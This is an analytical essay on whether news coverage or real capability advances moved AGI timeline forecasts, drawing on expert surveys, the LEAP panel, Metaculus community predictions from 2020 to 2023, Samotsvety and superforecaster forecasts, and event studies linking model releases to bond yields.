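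Even in 2023 the combined forecasts put the automation of surgeons and AI researchers later than HLMI, the point at which machines can do every task better than people. Different random groups answered these questions, but that should not produce such a contradiction. If thinking about a particular job makes people more cautious, as Grace and colleagues suggest, answers to the HLMI question may shift more with the general mood than answers about jobs.

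### Views on extinction did not follow the news

In the spring of 2023, coverage of AI emphasized the danger of human extinction more than any other subject, and by August the American public had become much more concerned about AI. If coverage had been changing researchers' minds in general, its effect should have been clearest in their views on extinction risk.

Researchers' concern about extremely bad outcomes fell or stayed the same between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The average answer fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median answers to two questions that asked more directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment were 5% and 10% in both years.

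This is some of the best evidence in the surveys against a broad media effect. It also fits researchers' views of the public debate. In 2023, 55% said people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, compared with 59% in 2022. People who believe that are unlikely to adopt a view because it is in the newspapers. But they might still trust a report about what a new model can do while ignoring a warning about where it will lead, so media coverage could still have affected their timelines.

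The answers to another question point slightly the other way. Respondents compared the first and second halves of their time in their own area of AI, and 60% thought progress had been faster in the second half, up from 56% in 2022 but below 67% in 2016. A larger rise might be expected if their own research had convinced them that AGI was much closer. They may instead have been reacting to language models built by other people, which they could have learned about from papers, colleagues or the news, or by trying them. This evidence is weak, because one extra year makes little difference to a comparison that spans a whole career.

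There is also little sign that researchers had simply adopted a consensus. In 2023, 46% thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI by "a moderate amount" and another 10% by "a lot". In Adamczewski's figures, the answers of those who named years ranged from 7 years at the 15th percentile to 50 years at the 85th. Herding would tend to produce a narrower range than this, although the range could have been even wider without it.

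### Researchers who had thought more about it

If coverage moved forecasts by prompting people to think about AGI, researchers who had barely considered it should have changed their forecasts more than those who had followed the debate for years. Grace and colleagues asked how much thought respondents had given to the subject, but published results by level of thought only for views about outcomes, not for HLMI dates. On the direct questions about extinction, those who had thought a lot gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Thinking about AI may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more. The anonymized answers are public, so other researchers could make the same comparison for dates. With data from both years, they could also check whether the less engaged group accounts for most of the shift.

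The number of years people had worked in their field made no significant difference to their 2023 forecasts for high-level machine intelligence. This makes it less likely that the shift in forecasts came from newcomers drawn to the field by the excitement. However, the comparison involved only about 200 people, split into four groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Asking the same people again

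None of the AI Impacts comparisons tracks individuals over time, so differences between surveys could reflect changes in who responded. Surveying the same people more than once can rule this out, at least among those who keep answering.

The 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* included some people who had answered in 2016. Its organizers also invited all 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 524 took part. The survey took place three years before ChatGPT, so it can only describe the quieter period between AlphaGo and GPT-3. The organizers changed the definition of HLMI and many other questions, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) advises against comparing much of the 2019 data directly with the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

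In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament on threats to human existence. The superforecasters' median chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%, according to Grace and colleagues. In September 2025 the institute published its first results on how accurate the participants' short-term forecasts had been. These results don't measure how the participants' expectations changed after ChatGPT, because that would require asking them the same questions again.

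The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) can do this, but it began only in the summer of 2025, with 339 experts. Most of its surveys, or "waves", have each dealt with a different subject. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025), on science and medicine, reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the fourth wave, on AI research and development, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth, on catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. Other waves have covered robotics, the economy and security.

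The Forecasting Research Institute did not repeat a question until its eighth survey wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The repeated question was about AI's effect on society by 2040. Experts and superforecasters raised their forecasts slightly, and the public barely raised theirs. On the question's scale, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The new averages were 8.06 for experts, 7.89 for superforecasters and 7.25 for the public.

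Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. They had all lived through the same nine months of launches and headlines, so if the publicity had strongly influenced the panel, far more people should have moved in the same direction.

The two waves were also too far apart to show any reaction to a particular launch. The first took place between June and August 2025, around the release of GPT-5. Many experts' timelines lengthened that autumn and shortened again in early 2026, but comparing the two waves would not have shown such a swing.

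The panel also made its first AGI forecasts in the eighth wave, and they are later than readers of recent headlines might expect. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost. It then asked when more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

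Those years assume that AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't would move the year by which the experts see a 50% chance of AGI to the late 2050s, though this calculation is rough because it combines medians from two separate questions. Even 2050 is three years later than the 2047 that machine-learning researchers gave for HLMI in 2023, although HLMI includes physical work. Three more years of heavy coverage had therefore not led every group of experts to expect AGI soon. The comparison doesn't show that experts' timelines have lengthened, since LEAP also includes economists and policy researchers and uses a different question.

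Forecasts of how a panel will judge AI can differ from forecasts of AI itself. In the first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panelists would judge AI progress by the end of 2030 to have been slow, moderate or rapid, and initially reported the answers as the probabilities of those outcomes. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of colleagues to call it rapid, would have seemed to give rapid progress a 25% chance. The institute revised its wording after readers objected. The AGI question has a similar problem, because a panelist might expect AGI in 2040 but think that colleagues will take several more years to agree that it has arrived.

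LEAP also shows how much the public's forecasts depend on the question. When the Sentience Institute asked Americans in 2023 when AGI would arrive, without defining the term, their median guess was a few years away. LEAP instead used a concrete test, asking when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The public's median was 2037, later than the experts' 2030 and the superforecasters' 2028.

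All three groups also expected the 80% success mark to reach only 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the eighth wave opened. On May 8, three days before the wave closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project are a much smaller group than the survey respondents, but they publish forecasts more often. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline among them, gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. But by November Lifland and colleagues all expected it in 2027. Because the same named people revise their forecasts, these shifts can't come from a change in who responds. But they study AI timelines for a living, so they are probably the people least likely to need news coverage to learn of a new result.

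## Forecasting platforms and the timing of their shifts, 2020 to 2023

The daily record of forecasts on Metaculus can show whether they shifted before or after a surge of coverage, while the AI Impacts surveys were too far apart to do so.

On Metaculus, the expected dates for AGI moved earlier by more years in the eight months before ChatGPT's release than in the months after it. Yet people often credit ChatGPT with shortening AGI timelines. For example, a reply in the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* gives little weight to superforecasters' 2022 forecasts because they came before "the dramatic shortening in timelines due to chatGPT".

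### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus counts only each user's latest forecast. It orders these forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the *n*th a weight proportional to e^√n. When a user revises or resubmits a forecast, it moves to the newest position.

The formula gives recent forecasts much more weight than older ones. One of the AGI questions had 354 forecasters in April 2022. With that many forecasts ordered by date, the newest counts about 250 times as much as the middle one. The newest 24 have about half of the weight, and the newest 70 have about 87%. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that on a question with *N* forecasters, about √*N* of them (19 here) need to make or update a forecast to change the community prediction substantially.

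Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight because many people never update theirs, and a forecast from before GPT-3 is weak evidence of what the forecaster thinks today. But the weighting also lets a few dozen people who forecast in the same week largely determine the published date. That date therefore responds quickly to both new information and passing moods.

### What the two AGI questions ask

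Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on January 18, 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. To count as weakly general, a single system must be able to do four things:

- pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by exchanging text
- score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
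- do well on the math section of the SAT, working from images of the exam
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms

The other main question, about general AI, opened that August and is much more demanding. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* has a copy of its conditions. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to identify it as a machine. It must follow instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, and average at least 90% on questions from many fields of expertise. It must also be good at programming problems of the kind used in job interviews.

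Both questions ask when such a system will be publicly known, so a system that a company built and kept secret would not settle either one.

Neither set of tests covers everything people can do. When the forecast date for weakly general AI moved earlier in April 2022, Ryan Carey warned other forum users that AI had already almost solved all four of the question's tasks, and that solving them would not be enough to automate all human work. A forecaster who saw a better language model that month could sensibly have moved this date years earlier without changing their mind about when AI would replace human workers.

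### How newcomers can move the median

Suppose 200 people each name one year for the arrival of AGI, and their answers are spread evenly from 2025 to 2065. The median is 2045. Then a launch makes the news and 100 newcomers join, all of whom expect AGI before 2035. Now 150 of the 300 forecasts (50 old and 100 new) fall before 2035, so the median drops ten years to 2035 although nobody has changed their mind.

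That calculation gives every forecaster equal weight. Under the Metaculus weights, the newest 100 of 300 forecasts would have about 97% of the total weight. If the newcomers' answers were spread evenly from 2025 to 2035, the median would fall to about 2030.

The real community prediction is harder to shift than this, because Metaculus asks each user for a whole probability distribution and combines the distributions, instead of taking the median of single years. A newcomer might give AGI a 60% chance before 2035 and spread the other 40% evenly over the following 30 years. If all 100 newcomers did that, the unweighted median would fall only to about 2041.

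### The dates from 2020 to 2023

Several people recorded the Metaculus community prediction at the time. On April 12, 2022, *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported a sudden drop, and Greg Colbourn replied with the highest and lowest dates from the previous two years. Six days later, *Mantic Monday 4/18/22*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2022), discussed a further fall. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the predicted dates as of October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* appeared in late March 2023, shortly after GPT-4's release. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, from about the same time, also gives the dates predicted a year earlier.

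| When | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – | Leong (reply) |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | Leong (reply) |
| Around March 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| April 12, 2022 | 2036 | – | Leong |
| April 18, 2022 | 2033 | – | Alexander |
| October 31, 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| Late March 2023 | about 2025 | about 2033 | *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* |
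| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |

The forecast date for weakly general AI fell by about eighteen years between early 2020 and August. It reached its low point within about six weeks of the mid-July excitement over GPT-3. The timing fits a reaction to that excitement and a reaction to the GPT-3 paper, published in May, equally well. The earliest date also came from only about 20 forecasters, so a few newcomers could have caused most of the fall. The question about general AI opened too late to provide forecasts from before GPT-3 for comparison.

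By October 2021, the forecast date for weakly general AI had moved fifteen years later, to 2047, and forecasts of general AI also drifted later throughout 2021. These shifts are harder to explain by capabilities alone. One commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* remembered 2021 as a year of important research showing that larger models kept getting better. But it was also a quiet year for public discussion of generative AI, and later dates are what we would expect if forecasts followed attention as the excitement over GPT-3 wore off.

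Other explanations are possible. Colbourn wondered whether forecasters were disappointed that OpenAI had not announced GPT-4. If so, they were treating the lack of news as evidence about the pace of progress. New forecasters were also still joining the question, and they may have been more cautious than the enthusiasts who found it first.

In spring 2022 the trend reversed, and the forecast date for weakly general AI moved from 2043 to 2039 in about a week, then to 2036 by April 12 and 2033 by April 18. Alexander called this the sharpest correction in the question's history, but noted that it only returned the date to where it had been in 2020. By the end of October the forecast had moved another five years earlier, to 2028.

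The forecast date for general AI fell from mid-2057 to 2040 over roughly the same months. But it fluctuated widely, from June 2036 at one point in July 2022 to July 2043 in September. A difference of a few years between the forecasts on any two days may therefore mean very little.

### Most of the fall came before the mass coverage

Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved about 17 years earlier, and more than 80% of that change had happened by October 31, 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The date for general AI moved about 26 years earlier, and about two thirds of that change had happened by the same day. News coverage of AI peaked between February and May 2023, ten to thirteen months after the April 2022 drop in the forecasts, so the mass coverage can't have caused most of either shift.

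Counting in years, however, understates the change in the later period. In spring 2022, Metaculus users expected to wait about 35 years for general AI. The expected wait fell to about 18 years by the end of October and to about eight and a half by spring 2023, roughly halving each time. The wait for weakly general AI fell from about 20 years to between five and six, and then to less than three. Once a milestone is expected within six years, its date can't move another fourteen years earlier. Opinion therefore also changed substantially during the months that included ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the peak in coverage, and media attention could have contributed to that part of the change.

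The two sets of forecasts on either side of that period are five months apart, so they can't show whether forecasts moved in the first days after ChatGPT's release or in February, when coverage increased sharply.

Some Metaculus watchers disagreed about the timing of the fall in the forecast arrival date for general AI. One person who plotted the forecasts in March 2023 found that the date had dropped by 5.5 years for every year that passed. Extending that line gave an arrival date in October 2025. Using only the forecasts since the start of 2022 gave a drop of 16 years per year and an arrival date of October 31, 2023. Another commenter saw in the same graph one steep change in early 2022 followed by little movement, which would make any straight line misleading.

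A third commenter thought the shift began in December 2021, before any of the well-known releases of 2022, and could not think of an event to explain it. Some replied that the data were too noisy to identify a month, while others suggested that people had begun to notice that language models did better when they wrote out their reasoning step by step. The forecast date for weakly general AI had also moved from 2047 to about 2042 before April. If the shift did start early, newspapers and the April releases would explain less of it, although a five-year change is well within the question's normal fluctuations.

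### What moved the date in April 2022

Leong thought recent papers had caused the drop. Alexander lists three candidates: DALL·E 2, an image generator; PaLM, Google's new language model; and Chinchilla, from DeepMind. All three appeared within about ten days. Chinchilla in particular gave forecasters a good reason to expect faster progress, because it showed that developers had been training large models inefficiently and could get better results from the same computing power.

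But Alexander did not find the releases impressive enough to explain why the expected wait had halved, from about twenty years to ten. They seemed no more important to him than GPT-3 or the original DALL·E, and there had been four or five equally exciting developments in the previous decade. If every such development halved the wait, five in a row would reduce twenty years to less than eight months. Forecasters who expect regular breakthroughs should not change their forecast much when another one arrives on schedule.

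Alexander also offered an alternative, social explanation. Many Metaculus users who forecast AI also read LessWrong, an online forum where people constantly discuss the dangers of AI. At the start of April, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced there that he had become extremely pessimistic and expected AI to kill everyone, probably fairly soon. According to Alexander, the post contained almost nothing new about timelines, but its emotional tone affected people strongly, and many who had been moderately worried a few months earlier were now very worried. Alexander admitted that he was one of the people panicking, and feared an information cascade in an insular group with a persuasive leading figure.

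An earlier LessWrong debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, about how suddenly AI would take off, had moved a related Metaculus forecast by a few percentage points. The debate introduced no new AI system, so discussion alone can move Metaculus forecasts. The change was small, though, and a good argument is a legitimate reason to change a forecast. Alexander did not know whether panic could also move forecasts.

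The alarm was spreading among people who had no particular forecast in mind. In *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, a discussion from April 2022, someone asked what dates the alarmed people expected. The questioner would not have been surprised by anything from two years to twenty, and had met others who shared the concern but had not looked into it. Someone replied on April 20, citing Metaculus but warning the questioner to check how its questions defined AGI.

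This weakens the argument from newspaper coverage. If Metaculus forecasters were following LessWrong and specialist accounts on Twitter, the coverage that mattered to them peaked in April 2022 rather than spring 2023. Their forecast date for AGI moved earlier within days of that peak. The timing rules out newspapers and television as the cause of the April shift, but not amplification within a specialist community.

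It doesn't establish amplification either. Yudkowsky's post, PaLM and DALL·E 2 all appeared in the same week, and the same people would have heard about all of them. The further fall between April and October is equally hard to attribute, because Gato was released in May. The question requires one system to pass all four tests, so a single network that could do many tasks was relevant evidence regardless of how much attention it got on social media.

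### How many of the forecasters were new

The number of people forecasting weakly general AI rose from 284 to 354 in the month before April 12, as Basil Halperin noted in reply to Leong. Another user estimated that 60 of them had joined in the last few days, and suspected that excitement about the papers, panic on LessWrong and attention from Alexander's readers had brought many people to the question. The user could not tell whether the newcomers had thought carefully about the new research or were following the crowd, because no money was at stake and people want to show which side they are on when it comes to this subject.

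The 70 newcomers could have caused the whole drop. If all forecasts had equal weight, a median of 2036 would require 177 of the 354 forecasts to be earlier than that. If every newcomer was in that half, the other 107 would have to come from the 284 existing forecasters, or 38% of them. That is quite possible, because a few days earlier, when the median was 2039, the combined forecast already gave weakly general AI a 30% chance within eight years. Under the real weights, an even smaller share of the existing forecasts would have been enough.

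However, not every newcomer is likely to have expected weakly general AI so soon, and existing users who revised their forecasts would also have been weighted more heavily. The drop probably came from both newcomers and revisions by existing users. Halperin wanted to separate the two effects, which would require each user's forecasts from before and after the drop. Halperin argued that newcomers' bets would be as informative as anyone else's in a market where people bet real money, but on a platform that is free to join, their arrival might only change whose opinion the median represents.

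By spring 2023 the same question had 747 forecasters, so more than half had arrived in the previous year. If none of the first 354 had updated their forecasts since April 2022, they would together have had about 0.01% of the weight. Comparing the two springs therefore means comparing two sets of recently active users, who may or may not be the same people.

### Forecasters with track records

If inexperienced users caused the swings, forecasters with good records should have moved less. Metaculus used to calculate a second forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users who had been accurate in the past. Metaculus also extremized this forecast, pushing the combined probability closer to 0% or 100% to correct for typical human biases.

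Metaculus compares the Metaculus Prediction with the ordinary community prediction using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. For all questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107 and the community prediction 0.108. On 46 resolved AI questions, they scored 0.128 and 0.198 respectively. This suggests the community prediction was less reliable on AI than on most subjects, although 46 questions is a small sample and few of them concerned anything like AGI.

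Users with good records did not necessarily expect AGI later than everyone else. For Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), 81 people predicted what date the platform's top forecasters would give for AGI two years after the question opened. Their median guess was May 2035, but the top forecasters' date turned out to be June 2030. Top forecasters therefore already had an early date five months before ChatGPT's release. This counts against the idea that short timelines in 2022 came mainly from excitable newcomers, but it doesn't show how much the top forecasters' dates had changed that spring.

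Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong records on other platforms, forecast AGI before and after ChatGPT's release. In September 2022, the group gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2022). On January 21, 2023, seven weeks after the release, it gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2023). Members also each gave a year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, and these years averaged 2041.

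The difference between the September and January forecasts is large, although the group described its September figures as "a bit lower". The January forecasts have a 50% date of 2041, which implies a chance slightly above 50% by late 2042, compared with 32% in the September forecasts. Some of the difference may come from the wording. In September AGI meant a transformation as profound as if cheap AI could fully replace human labor, while in January it meant passing an adversarial Turing test against a very knowledgeable person who could consult experts. The January test is not obviously easier, since Samotsvety warned that judges might still be able to unmask an AI long after it had become very valuable.

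One of Samotsvety's reasons for the change came from a news story that Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI. Although members learned this from the news, it was real information, since the money could speed up AI development. They had also spent a lot of time using the latest systems and had seen other people build exciting applications with them. After more time to think, they relied less on general statistical rules about how often technologies arrive and more on how AI might develop year by year. Samotsvety did not estimate how much each reason contributed.

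The group had also discussed how much to worry about selection effects in the arguments its members came across. Several had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a major concern. In September, the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining the group gave AGI a 26% chance within 20 years, compared with 32% for all eleven. That difference is consistent with the movement shortening its members' timelines, but the five gave AGI a slightly higher chance by 2100 than the whole group did.

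The Samotsvety co-founder who compiled the September forecasts gave little weight to Metaculus on AI. The co-founder argued that Metaculus rewarded people for making shallow forecasts on many questions, and that probably fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done the equivalent of reading one long report on the subject. Shallow forecasts may be more sensitive to current sentiment.

Some Metaculus dates were hard to reconcile with each other. In the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, Christopher King pointed out that users expected superintelligence about three and a half years after weakly general AI. On the two main questions, they expected general AI about eight years after weakly general AI. Together, the forecasts put superintelligence several years before general AI, whose criteria included being able to assemble a model car.

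### Superforecasters who saw the same releases

Participants in the 2022 tournament on threats to human existence forecast when a single AI system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions, solve interview-level programming problems and learn Montezuma's Revenge. Hadshar describes this milestone as harder than weakly general AI on Metaculus but easier than general AI, mainly because it requires no robotics. When the tournament closed on October 31, 2022, the Metaculus forecasts were 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI. The median tournament forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts.

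The superforecasters had seen the same spring releases as Metaculus users, including DALL·E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla, but their date was still twenty years later than the Metaculus date for a harder test. The releases did not lead every informed forecaster to expect AGI soon. How people interpreted them must have depended on something else, such as how closely they followed AI research or which online communities they belonged to. Either could produce shorter timelines on Metaculus, but only the influence of online communities would suggest that excitement was the cause.

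A survey after the tournament used nearly the same definition of AGI as Samotsvety's September forecasts, so the two can be compared more closely. The median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, whereas Samotsvety had given 32% within 20 years. The survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023. ChatGPT came out during that time, but some people will have answered before they could try it. The answers were not very consistent, since about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a chance of at least 50%, but 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years.

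Todd's comparison of forecasts with events suggests that resisting the excitement did not make superforecasters more accurate about AI.

### From forecasts back to the news

The April 2022 drop on Metaculus soon became news itself. A user of a technology forum copied Leong's post from Reddit into *Proto-AGI/First Generation AGI News and Discussions*, with a comment that the date had by then moved nine years earlier instead of six. According to the comment, a few more big, "or at least big feeling", releases would bring it to between 2029 and 2031. On April 18 Alexander wrote that everyone had been talking about the question. The next day another blogger passed on Alexander's account in *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), and later updated the title with "2029!!"

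Metaculus's forecast date for weakly general AI fell by another three years between Leong's post and Alexander's. Some people who read about the drop presumably added their own forecasts. But the date had been falling before anyone wrote about it, and forecasters who were slow to react to the April releases would have produced the same pattern.

News outlets simplified the forecasts. The Decoder's headline called a system that could pass four specific tests "human-like AI", and the article described weakly general AI as able to do everything a typical college graduate finds easy. It also said the robotics condition for general AI was assembling a car, but Metaculus requires only a scale model. The coverage reported that the date for weakly general AI had moved from 2050 in early 2020 to 2042 and then to 2026. It left out that the date had already been 2032 in August 2020 before going back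 up to 2047, which made an erratic series look like a steady approach.

Metaculus also shows news articles to its forecasters. Its NewsMatch feature uses a machine-learning model to find articles relevant to each question, and users can vote on whether an article helped. The feature could make forecasters better informed, but it also means they can come across press coverage without looking for it, including coverage of earlier forecasts.

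Other forecasters used the Metaculus dates and definitions too. The market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, on the betting site Manifold, was based on the Metaculus date for weakly general AI, which was then October 18, 2025. Samotsvety based its January definition of AGI on another Metaculus question. It made the forecasts for the research group Epoch's review of AI timelines, which also included Metaculus. According to Hadshar, some teams in the 2022 tournament argued for shorter timelines on the grounds that other people's forecasts had recently moved earlier.

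Borrowing like this can lead people to count the same shift twice. For example, a tournament team might move its AGI date two years earlier because the Metaculus forecast moved, and a reviewer might then average the two forecasts. If excitement on LessWrong caused the Metaculus shift, it has also influenced the forecasts of people who never visited LessWrong.

The influence had limits. The tournament teams knew that other forecasts had moved, but the superforecasters' median was still 2060. Traders on the Manifold market at one point gave a 29% chance of weak AGI by the end of 2025, although the Metaculus date on which the market was based had implied more than 50%. One trader bet against it because the criteria included the game Montezuma's Revenge and required a single unified system.

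Some readers of the forecasts were just as skeptical. In the March 2023 forum discussion of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, Guy Raveh considered such forecasts no more informative than a coin flip. A commenter on the LessWrong version said that before the public could use the models, news about AGI had the same breathless tone as cryptocurrency scams. The commenter thought people could tell that GPT-4 worked, unlike earlier heavily promoted systems, only by trying it.

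## Separating the effect of coverage from the effect of new capabilities

A big advance affects both reporters and forecasters, so coverage of AI and forecasts of AGI could rise and fall together for years even if no forecaster read the news. To measure the effect of coverage, researchers need periods when attention and real progress moved in different directions.

### How a correlation misleads

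Suppose someone records three things every week. *C* is capability news, meaning how much more (or less) AI systems turned out to be able to do than people had expected. *M* is the amount of media coverage, and *F* is the change in the forecast date for AGI, in years. Coverage depends partly on capability news and partly on everything else that affects the press, such as a celebrity's post or a shortage of other stories, which we can call *u*. Measuring everything relative to its average gives two equations:

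*M* = *C* + *u*

*F* = *bM* + *gC*

Here *b* is the effect of coverage on forecasts, and *g* is the effect that capability news has without any help from the press. Someone who leaves out capability news and fits a straight line to forecasts and coverage alone will get a slope of

*b* + *g* × Cov(*C*, *M*) / Var(*M*)

instead of *b*. Everything after the first plus sign is bias. Suppose coverage has no effect (*b* = 0), each unit of capability news brings the forecast date two years earlier (*g* = −2), and *C* and *u* are independent with a variance of 1. Then Cov(*C*, *M*) is 1, Var(*M*) is 2, and the slope is −1. Each unit of coverage seems to bring AGI a year closer, although forecasters are ignoring the press completely.

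Four equally common kinds of week are enough to produce this result:

| Capability news (*C*) | Other influences on the press (*u*) | Coverage (*M*) | Forecast date moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 years earlier |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 years earlier |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 years later |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 2 years later |

Comparing weeks with equal capability news gives the correct estimate of coverage's effect on the forecast, which is zero. In the two weeks with good capability news, the forecast changes by the same amount even though one week had much more coverage. Comparing weeks by coverage alone makes the effect look large, because the forecast date moves earlier in the week with the most coverage and later in the week with the least.

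That comparison requires a measure of capability news, and any real measure will contain errors. If the measure is *C* plus random error with a variance of 1, including it in the regression shrinks the false effect of coverage from −1 to about −0.67 but doesn't remove it, because coverage still carries some information about the true *C* that the measure missed.

One candidate for measuring *C* is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Wiblin describes as a blend of AI performance on 40 benchmarks. The index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times faster from September 2024. But *C* measures surprises, so a researcher would have to compare the index with what people had predicted.

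People also disagree about what a benchmark result means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* cites Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose AGI timelines differ partly because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poorer guide to progress toward human-level AI than Lifland does. The same test score could therefore be a much larger *C* for Lifland than for Erdil.

### Event studies

An event study tests whether a series changes more around dated events than it normally does. For AGI forecasts, a researcher could list model launches, look up Metaculus's forecast date for AGI three weeks before and three weeks after each launch, and average the changes. They could then repeat the calculation thousands of times, each time using the same number of randomly chosen dates. If hardly any random set gives an average change as large as the launches do, chance is an unlikely explanation.

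This would measure the combined effect of launches and their publicity. To isolate the effect of coverage, a researcher would also have to compare launches of similar technical importance that got very different amounts of attention. That would require daily forecasts, daily article counts and a rating of each launch's importance, ideally made by people who hadn't seen how the forecasts moved.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, come closest to such a study, though they were studying bonds. They took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and found that interest rates on long-term US government bonds fell around those dates. To judge whether investors had received good or bad news about AI progress, they checked whether the median Metaculus forecast date for general AI moved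 earlier or later between 15 trading days before each release and 15 after.

The Metaculus date moved earlier around 17 of the 30 releases and later around 13. Thirty tosses of a fair coin would give at least 17 heads about 29% of the time, so this is no evidence that a release usually shortens timelines. Prediction markets may often move quickly toward shorter timelines after major releases, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes, but on Metaculus moves toward longer timelines were almost as common.

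Counting how often the forecast date moved earlier or later ignores the size of each change, and a few large shifts could matter more than many small ones. The results also varied by year, with the date moving earlier around five of the seven releases up to the end of 2023, three of the seven in 2024 and nine of the sixteen in 2025.

Andrews and Farboodi treat a change in the Metaculus forecast as a sign of what people learned from a release. If publicity moves the forecast, some of their labels measure publicity instead. They have some evidence that the changes were more than noise, even though nobody stakes money on the site. Bond yields fell by a statistically significant amount around releases that moved the AGI date earlier, but not around the others. The rank correlation between changes in the Metaculus date and in 20-year Treasury yields was 0.59 over the shorter window, where 1 would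 mean the two orderings matched exactly.

But investors and forecasters read many of the same stories, so both could have been responding to coverage. Andrews and Farboodi control for the general mood of economic news, but not for the volume of AI news. Over a window twice as long, the correlation also fell to 0.17, which is not statistically significant. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) extended an earlier version of the study to 47 models, including many with publicly downloadable weights, and found no meaningful difference in bond yields between cases where the Metaculus date had moved earlier and cases where it had moved later.

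### Crowded weeks, early leaks and uncertain dates

AI companies often release models within days of one another. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude both came out on March 14, 2023. In August 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released a downloadable model on the same day, two days before GPT-5. An event study can't attribute a change in forecasts to just one of several releases this close together.

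Andrews and Farboodi deal with overlapping windows by estimating an average effect for each day before and after a release, and adding the effects when a date falls in several windows. This works if every release has the same pattern of effects. They acknowledge that the pattern may differ between releases, and a minor update probably does affect people differently from GPT-4.

The windows also overlap, which makes the count of 17 to 13 less informative than it looks. Five of the 2025 releases came between January 30 and February 27, so a single change in the Metaculus date in mid-February, whatever its cause, could count in all five windows.

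Leaks spread the news of a model release over a longer period. Andrews and Farboodi note that METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did, and that bond yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the average release. Coverage of a launch can't explain a fall in yields that began before the launch, although rumors might.

Even the date of a release can be uncertain. Andrews and Farboodi date Google's Gemini 2.0 to January 30, 2025, when a version called Flash came out, while Björkegren dates it to December 11, 2024. They date xAI's Grok 1.5 to May 15 and March 28, 2024, respectively. Both gaps are longer than the three weeks that the shorter event window covers on either side of a release, so one study could include a change in forecasts that the other misses.

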